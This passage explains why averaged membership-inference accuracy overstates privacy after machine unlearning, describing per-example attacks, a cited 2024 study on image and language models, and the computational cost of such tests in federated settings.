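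The average accuracy of even a sensitive attack can hide a serious leak. Suppose a client held 1,000 scans, and after removal an attacker can identify 20 of them with certainty but has to guess about the rest. The attack's average accuracy is 51%, which looks like near-perfect privacy. The 20 exposed scans are probably unusual ones, which a model has to memorise because nothing else in the data resembles them.

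Stronger tests examine each example separately. An attacker can train many models with a given example and many without it, apply the removal to the first group, and learn how the two groups' outputs on that example differ. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy*, compared these attacks with the usual ones, which apply one rule to all examples. The per-example attacks were considerably stronger on both image and language models, so the usual tests had overstated how well removal protects privacy. Some methods made certain examples to be forgotten harder to identify and others easier. Removal could also make retained examples more vulnerable.

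The comparison of 100 unlearned ResNet-9 models with 100 retrained ones followed the same principle by evaluating each image separately. These tests take a lot of computation because they require many retrained models, and Xu and colleagues consider the strongest of them often impractical for large language models. In a federation, the remaining clients would also have to repeat the whole training for each extra model.
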